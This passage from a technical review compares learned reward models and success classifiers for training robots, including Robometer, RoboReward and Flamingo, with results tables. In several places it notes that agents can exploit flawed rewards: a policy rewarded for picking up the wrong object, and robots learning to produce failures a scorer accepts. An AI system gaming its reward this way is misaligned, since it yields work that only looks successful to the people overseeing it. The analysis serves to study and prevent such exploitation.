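| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Value-order correlation hardly changed, while the ranking improved greatly. The first column alone gives no reason to prefer the last model. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding comparisons lowered the value-order correlation from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74.

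More than half of the improvement came from comparisons that included no real failures. Tian and colleagues are probably right that failures help, but earlier models fell short partly because they learned from only one video at a time.

### Training robots with Robometer

Better ranking also led to better robot policies. Liang and colleagues started with a policy that put a bowl on a table in 20% of trials, and trained it further with rewards from Robometer. They also used Robometer to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. After about 45 minutes, success reached 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, the strongest earlier model in their tests. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on it,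 Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

These are the most useful results in this area because they show what happened after an agent optimised the reward. But 45 minutes is a short time to find rare errors, and the outcomes of both tasks are clearly visible on camera.

Robometer can also detect failures during use. On 100 recordings from a robot arm, 70 of them failures, its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. F1 combines the share of failures that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.83 for pouring pebbles but only 0.58 for folding a towel.

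Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot directly measure contact forces or grip stability, and may miss failures that depend on them until something visible happens. It also uses only a small sample of frames, eight per video in training. In a 40-second attempt, eight evenly spaced frames are more than 5 seconds apart, so a brief collision could fall between two of them. If the collision knocks over a bowl, later frames will show the bowl on its side.

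Robometer doesn't use a goal frame or a latent distance. *ROBOMETER* compares it with a version of Dopamine that normally takes a goal image, but Liang and colleagues ran Dopamine without the image so that every model had the same input. Dopamine's low ranking score of 0.45 is therefore not evidence against goal images.

### Classifiers that answer yes or no

A *success classifier* only has to decide whether the task is done. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to do this. They gave it short clips and questions such as whether the robot had inserted a medium gear. People had labelled the frames that showed success in about 100,000 recordings. Du and colleagues compared the trained model with a smaller image classifier that other engineers had built specifically for the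 gear tasks.

They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes that the classifier accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. For inserting a medium gear, the results were:

| Test recordings | Purpose-built classifier | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and scene as in training | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Camera on the other side of the basket | 53.1% | 89.8% |
| Extra objects in the basket | 85.0% | 95.6% |

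The purpose-built classifier was better than Flamingo in familiar conditions but nearly useless from the other camera. Flamingo's broad training made it much less sensitive to the change of camera, but it had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Its accuracy was 59.3% in a simulated house, on instructions unlike those in training, and 62% on everyday videos of people.

These classifiers learn from failures as well as successes, an advantage over measuring distance to a goal frame. But if most attempts fail, a classifier with 94% accuracy can still produce many false positives. Du and colleagues warn that using such a classifier as a reward requires further work on false positives and on agents that exploit them. They had done only early tests of policies trained this way.

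### Waiting, and looking from another side

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, describe a simple way to require success to last. The robot already has a visual encoder and recordings of successful demonstrations. They would store the embedding of each demonstration's last frame and score a new frame $z$ by its distance to the nearest stored ones. The reward uses the lowest score $s$ in the last $m$ frames of the attempt:

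$$s^{\text{pers}} = \min_{j = 0, \dots, m-1} s(z_{T-j}).$$

If the mug slips out of the gripper at the end and the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.3. A hand that stays in front of the mug still gets 0.9.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* is a proposal and reports no results for this reward. Its only success rate, 28 of 50 trials, is for a policy trained by imitation, which the reward is meant to improve. Schaffer and colleagues plan to test the reward on near misses, including a cube beside the container and a cube still held above it. They aim for the reward to accept at least 90% of successes and at most 2% of failures.

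Those targets would be much more useful if training started from a policy that already works. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, a scorer that barely meets both targets gives 69% of its rewards to failures. If 56 in 100 succeed, as with their current policy, that share is below 2%. The share could rise again during training if the robot learns to produce the particular failures that the scorer accepts.

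Schaffer and colleagues also suggest using several views when one can't separate success from a near miss. From one camera, a hand anywhere on the line between the lens and the mug covers the mug. A side camera's line to the mug crosses the first line only at the mug. If the reward uses the lower of the two similarity scores, a hand that hovers well in front of the mug will fail in the side view. An open gripper around the mug would still look much like a closed one, though, and someone has to photograph the goal from both camera positions. The gear results also suggest that a scorer trained on one view may not work from another.

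Changing the goal frame can be simpler than adding a camera. If the photograph shows the mug 10 centimetres above the desk, a robot that isn't holding it can't match the picture for long. A person can address accidents along the way with a rule that covers the whole attempt, such as that the bowl must never tip over. Tian and colleagues discuss such rules and note that they have been hard to extend to the variety of ordinary scenes. This rule needs a measurement of the bowl's angle, which is an engineered state feature. The width of the gripper's opening is another, and most robots already measure it. It is zero when the fingers have closed on nothing, but matches the mug's width when they are gripping the mug.
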